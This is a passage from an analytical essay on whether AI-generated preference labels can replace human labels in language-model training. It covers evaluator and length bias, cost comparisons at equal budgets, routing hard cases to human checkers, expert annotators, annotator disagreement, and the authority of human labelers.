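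Evaluator bias is a less likely explanation for their other main result, that GPT-4's labels added little or nothing once GPT-4 had written the SFT answers. Both students were trained on GPT-4's text, but only one was also trained on its labels, so a biased evaluator should have favoured that one.

### Why human raters don't settle everything

People also favour longer outputs, which accounted for much of the gain on summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiments and probably for some of the gain in AlpacaFarm.

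A mild human preference can also become a strong one during training. In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the scores of a reward model trained on those choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing also removed some of the data, which may account for part of the drop. Even so, this reward model seems to have learned little from the human labels besides length.

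A confident tone may similarly mislead people. Crowdworkers rated Gudibande and colleagues' best student model highly, although it had copied ChatGPT's tone much better than ChatGPT's knowledge. The researchers didn't vary tone separately, so we can't tell how much it raised the ratings. Human raters are therefore a good check on whether an AI evaluator favours related models, but a poor one on biases that people and models share.

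### What survives without AI evaluators

The case for replacing human labels with AI labels is still fairly strong without the AI-scored results. Human raters produced the ties in the experiments by Lee and colleagues and the harmlessness ratings in Constitutional AI. The AlpacaFarm result, which counts against full equality between the two kinds of label, also came from human raters.

Results on tests with checkable answers also remain reliable. Olmo 3's gains in mathematics from DPO don't depend on an evaluator's preferences, and neither do the gains from on-policy distillation. Even with AI evaluators, Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical questions. The chat gains of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are less certain because they were measured with AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length but not for an evaluator's preference for models related to it.

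In chat, there is little support for the claim that copying a strong teacher works as well as preference tuning, because only AI evaluators scored the two kinds of student in the main comparison. People did judge LIMA, which had only SFT, favourably against the preference-tuned Davinci003, but LIMA had a different base model and was trained mostly on answers written by people. A direct human test wouldn't be expensive. If people preferred one kind of student 56% of the time, about 550 independent comparisons, fewer than the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

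## What do human labels still supply?

Human labels cost so much more than AI labels that a developer needs a specific reason to buy them. In a recent comparison at equal cost, AI-generated data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data did better only at $13,000, and only in some cases. Human labels seem to be worth more when people check the examples an AI critic is likely to get wrong, and when they have the knowledge or time to check them properly. Human labels can also record disagreement, and a representative group of labelers can have real influence over how a model behaves.

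### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues used the same pairs for their human and AI training runs, so their comparison ignores the difference in price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compares human and synthetic data at equal budgets. It estimates that a human example costs $1.30, based on crowdworker costs for an older Anthropic dataset. A synthetic example cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. So $1,000 buys 769 human examples, about 98,000 synthetic conversations or about 52,000 synthetic summaries.

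A small open model (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) generated the synthetic data by taking on a random persona and writing a conversation or a Reddit-style post, then two candidate answers. Qwen3-32B compared each pair 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label. The human data for helpfulness came from HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons NVIDIA collected, and two older datasets. The human data for summaries came from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries.

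The study trained three open base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. Budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000. Human data also had a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 examples, because a few hundred are too few to train on meaningfully. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in 2,048 test examples.

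Synthetic data produced most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. Raising the synthetic data budget to $1,000 lowered Olmo's win rate on helpfulness from 87.6% to 79.4% and raised the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence from 5.5% to 17.5%. Students trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained models up to $1,000. At $13,000 they overtook the best students trained on synthetic data for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

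On summaries, models trained on human data never performed as well as those trained on synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen's win rate was 41% before training, fell to 20% after $300 of human data, and rose to only 53% after $15,600.

Mixing the two sources didn't help either. The researchers spent 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. At 95%, this bought 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic ones for a helpfulness student. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. With the mixture, Llama's summaries won only 52 to 56% of comparisons, less than with human data alone, even though it contained almost as many human examples. The synthetic examples seem to have interfered with the human ones, whereas the AI labels in Lee and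 colleagues' mixture merely added nothing.

### Labels, prompts and answers

These results show what a developer can get for a given budget, but they don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the human and synthetic datasets also contain different prompts and answers. The researchers gave the model that wrote the synthetic conversations a sample from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset as a guide to format and length, then filtered its output to match that dataset's lengths. The helpfulness test came from the same dataset. HelpSteer3's examples are much longer, averaging 1,052 tokens against 180, so the students trained on synthetic data had learned from text that was more like the test.

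The prices are also hard to compare. The Tülu 3 team had already trained the generator on answers from people and GPT-4o, and the price of one cent per example doesn't include that work. The human price is probably too low for HelpSteer3, because three to five people judged each pair and gave written reasons (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Lambert notes that human preference data can cost more than $10 per prompt, which would raise the price of the top tier from $13,000 to over $100,000.

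One AI evaluator produced all the win rates, and two of the paper's authors checked it on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons, that 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 74%, so the check is weak evidence of whose taste in summaries the evaluator shares. The evaluator was also instructed to ignore tone and to put format and conciseness first. The people who labelled the Reddit summaries may have had other priorities, which would put students trained on their labels at a disadvantage.

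The researchers could isolate the effect of the labels by paying people to judge 10,000 of the synthetic pairs and training a second student on those judgements. Until someone does this, the study is strong evidence that synthetic datasets are cheap, but only weak evidence that human judgements add nothing.

### Sending people the hard cases

A small number of human labels can help more if people see only the pairs the critic probably got wrong. Suppose a critic has mislabelled 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, and a developer can afford human labels for 700. People match the consensus 85% of the time.

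| | 700 random pairs | 700 suspicious pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among them | 140 | 420 |
| Wrong labels that people correct | 119 | 357 |
| Right labels that people spoil | 84 | 42 |
| Net improvement | 35 | 315 |

The second column assumes that 60% of the suspicious pairs are mislabelled. With random pairs, the labelers' mistakes cancel most of the benefit, which may be one reason simple mixtures disappoint. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues improved their student models by choosing which pairs people labelled, and Miranda and colleagues improved their reward models the same way. To find the suspicious pairs, Xu and colleagues used a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels, because the pairs it scored strangely were often ones that GPT-4o had mislabelled.

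Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to steer AI labelling on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and had people verify a small part. They then tested a reward model on the verified pairs and had AI critics label unverified pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. The critics' prompts included similar pairs that people had labelled. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs. Their reward models and AI critics then filtered the rest with no further human work, leaving 26 million. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the result beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks.

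They also measured how much the human checking contributed, using only the first round. Their initial reward model had an average score of 71.0.

| Who checked the new pairs | Change in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| AI critics alone | +0.1 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the answers | +0.4 |
| People who also saw AI-written notes on what to look for | +1.1 |
| People with the notes, search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

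The first row comes from a separate comparison, in which human checking added 2.3 points. In the other three rows, the same people labelled a different set of pairs each time. The choice of set alone could shift the result by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point difference may be due to chance. Unaided human judgement was therefore hardly better than the critics'. Most of the gain came when people looked things up, ran code with an AI's help and then took responsibility for the verdict. An AI critic with the same search tools would be the natural comparison and might close some of the gap.

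### Expert knowledge

NVIDIA was more selective about who labeled its HelpSteer3 dataset, which has about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. Labelers needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in languages other than English. They could search the web but, unlike the Skywork annotators, could not use AI tools.

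Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama model on several datasets, then tested them on JudgeBench, which measures how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The human-labelled English data in HelpSteer3 gave 73.7% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for NVIDIA's older human dataset and 66.9% and 64.9% for two datasets that combine human and AI labels. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, and no AI critic labelled the HelpSteer3 pairs for comparison. The researchers say they know of no evidence on how well a model playing a specialist does against a real specialist.

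The science comparisons are weak evidence that labelers' expertise matters. A reward model trained on these 4,918 comparisons did about as well overall as one trained on 18,638 general comparisons. Each specialist label may have been more informative, but harder questions could also explain the result.

Software engineers who labeled code were asked to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on their labels learned something other than correctness, picking the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, barely better than guessing. Running the code is a better way to find out whether it works. Engineers can judge what makes code pleasant to maintain, though an AI critic might manage this too if its instructions described it well.

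Careful recruitment also didn't remove the usual bias towards length. The English reward model scored a short correct answer above a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was longer. For the reward model trained on the other languages, the drop was only from 84.7% to 78.3%. That model also scored higher on RM-Bench, a test that includes similar comparisons. But reinforcement learning with the English model raised the student's score on Arena-Hard, which an AI evaluator grades, from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the other model. Part of that lead may reflect the evaluator's own bias towards long answers. Either way, the reversal is a reason not to assume that Skywork's gains on reward-model benchmarks would carry over to students.

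### Disagreement among people

A critic that reliably predicts the majority's choice can still lose information about everyone else. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. If a different person labels each of many such pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward gap is

$$r_{\text{blunt}} - r_{\text{gentle}} = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a student that used to write both kinds equally often will then write the blunt answer 60% of the time, matching the share of people who like it. A critic that picks the blunt answer in 95% of the pairs produces a gap of 2.94, and its student writes the blunt answer 95% of the time. Strong optimisation also makes blunt answers more frequent, whoever supplies the labels. With $\beta = 0.25$, even the student trained on human labels writes the blunt answer 84% of the time.

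GPT-4's labels in AlpacaFarm varied much less than the crowdworkers'. Some of the human variation was surely carelessness, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) warns against treating all disagreement as meaningful. Losing that variation matters when it reflects real differences in what people want.

Models have been poor at predicting how people would split over a label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On items that clearly divided people, reasoning models trained on problems with one right answer came closer to the human split than ordinary chat models in only 18% of matched comparisons. Asking a model directly for the share of people who would choose a label nearly always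 worked better than sampling ten verdicts and counting them. On chatbot answers, adding worked examples made the predicted split less accurate in every comparison. In a typical failure reported in *Bridging the Gap* (2025), two of five annotators called a post offensive, and the model predicted that none would.

These were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer evidence is a little more encouraging. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed with people mainly on texts that people also disagreed about, and they disagreed more with one another on those texts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20% of samples. A panel of different critics could therefore help a developer find contested cases, but it wouldn't show how many people hold each view or who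 they are.

Human datasets often discard this information as well. HelpSteer3 kept the three judgements of each pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. Majority voting can also hide minority views. A view held by 10% of people wins a vote among three random labelers less than 3% of the time. A developer who wants to know what a minority or a particular region prefers has to keep the individual labels and record who gave them. None of these experiments trained a student and then asked such a group to judge the result, so they don't show how much AI labels disadvantage the group in practice.

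A product's users may also want things that a general critic doesn't know about, such as a firm's house style. Lambert writes that no one has studied whether human data gives developers finer control in real products. But signals from users aren't always useful. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, the worst human source was the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which records votes by Reddit readers. Training on it made all three models worse. Readers vote for jokes and for comments they happen to see first, and forum comments don't sound much like an assistant's replies.

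### What the laboratories do

Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He is well placed to know, but he cites no laboratory document for this. Wang and colleagues offer indirect support, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, despite having the strongest models. This is evidence of demand for expert work, but not specifically for preference comparisons, because specialists also write test questions, reference answers and grading criteria.

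The laboratories' own publications indicate that large developers still use human judgements, but don't establish that they gain an advantage from them. Alibaba's Qwen3 report describes using a reward model trained on human preferences as part of the last stage of its flagship's training. NVIDIA combines human comparisons with AI feedback in several of its Nemotron models, but it gave HelpSteer3 away under a licence that allows commercial use, so competitors can use that data too. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that Anthropic had production-grade human labels in 2025, but also that an assistant could score about as well without them. DeepSeek's 2026 report mentions only a small set of human annotations for tasks that a program can't check.

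Companies may also buy human labels for legal reasons. Wang and colleagues explain that OpenAI's terms can restrict the commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4. NVIDIA avoided this problem by hiring people to label its data and by replacing any ChatGPT answers in its conversations. A company that needs to avoid these restrictions would pay for human labels even if GPT-4's were just as good.

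### Predicting people and consulting them

Some reasons for asking people don't depend on how well a model predicts their answers. If annotators provide evidence, what matters is whether they are right. On Coyne's account, if annotators have authority, the developer should follow their decision because of who they are, even while disagreeing with it. A developer who uses an AI to predict their choices, even perfectly, has therefore not consulted them.

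Whether this matters depends on the question. Coyne recommends different roles for annotators in four examples, and each role has different implications for replacing them with an AI critic.

| Question | Annotators' role | What a critic would need |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly to extend the designers' judgement | Clear instructions from the designers |
| Is this medication dose correct? | To give evidence about a fact | Reliable medical knowledge |
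| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | To give evidence about a community's standards | An accurate picture of those standards |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | To decide with authority | A mandate, which no amount of accuracy provides |

The last question has a correct answer, but whether a widely used model should refuse to give it is a political choice, and Coyne argues that the public should have a say in it. Coyne accepts that a company is entitled to decide its own product's style, and gives that entitlement some weight on other matters, but thinks democratic input matters more for decisions that strongly affect the public.

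Few existing human labels have this kind of authority. Coyne suggests two conditions for it: the annotators must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. The wording of the question also matters, because annotators who answer "Is this offensive?" provide evidence, while those who answer "Should the system be able to produce this?" make a decision. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT met neither condition. The researchers preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. That makes sense for people who extend the designers' judgement, but would make no sense for representatives. Replacing such contractors with an AI critic therefore takes no authority away from anyone. Coyne worries more that a company might advertise its annotators as independent while keeping control, and so appear to share responsibility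 that it still holds.

AI labelling can also be combined with public authority. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, and a model applies them to individual answers, as contractors once applied OpenAI's judgement. The group then makes a few dozen decisions instead of a hundred thousand. But principles leave gaps. If the group asks for fairness to all political views, someone still has to decide whether declining the election question is fair. If the model decides this alone, it is making part of the group's decision, so the group would need to see at least the contested cases.
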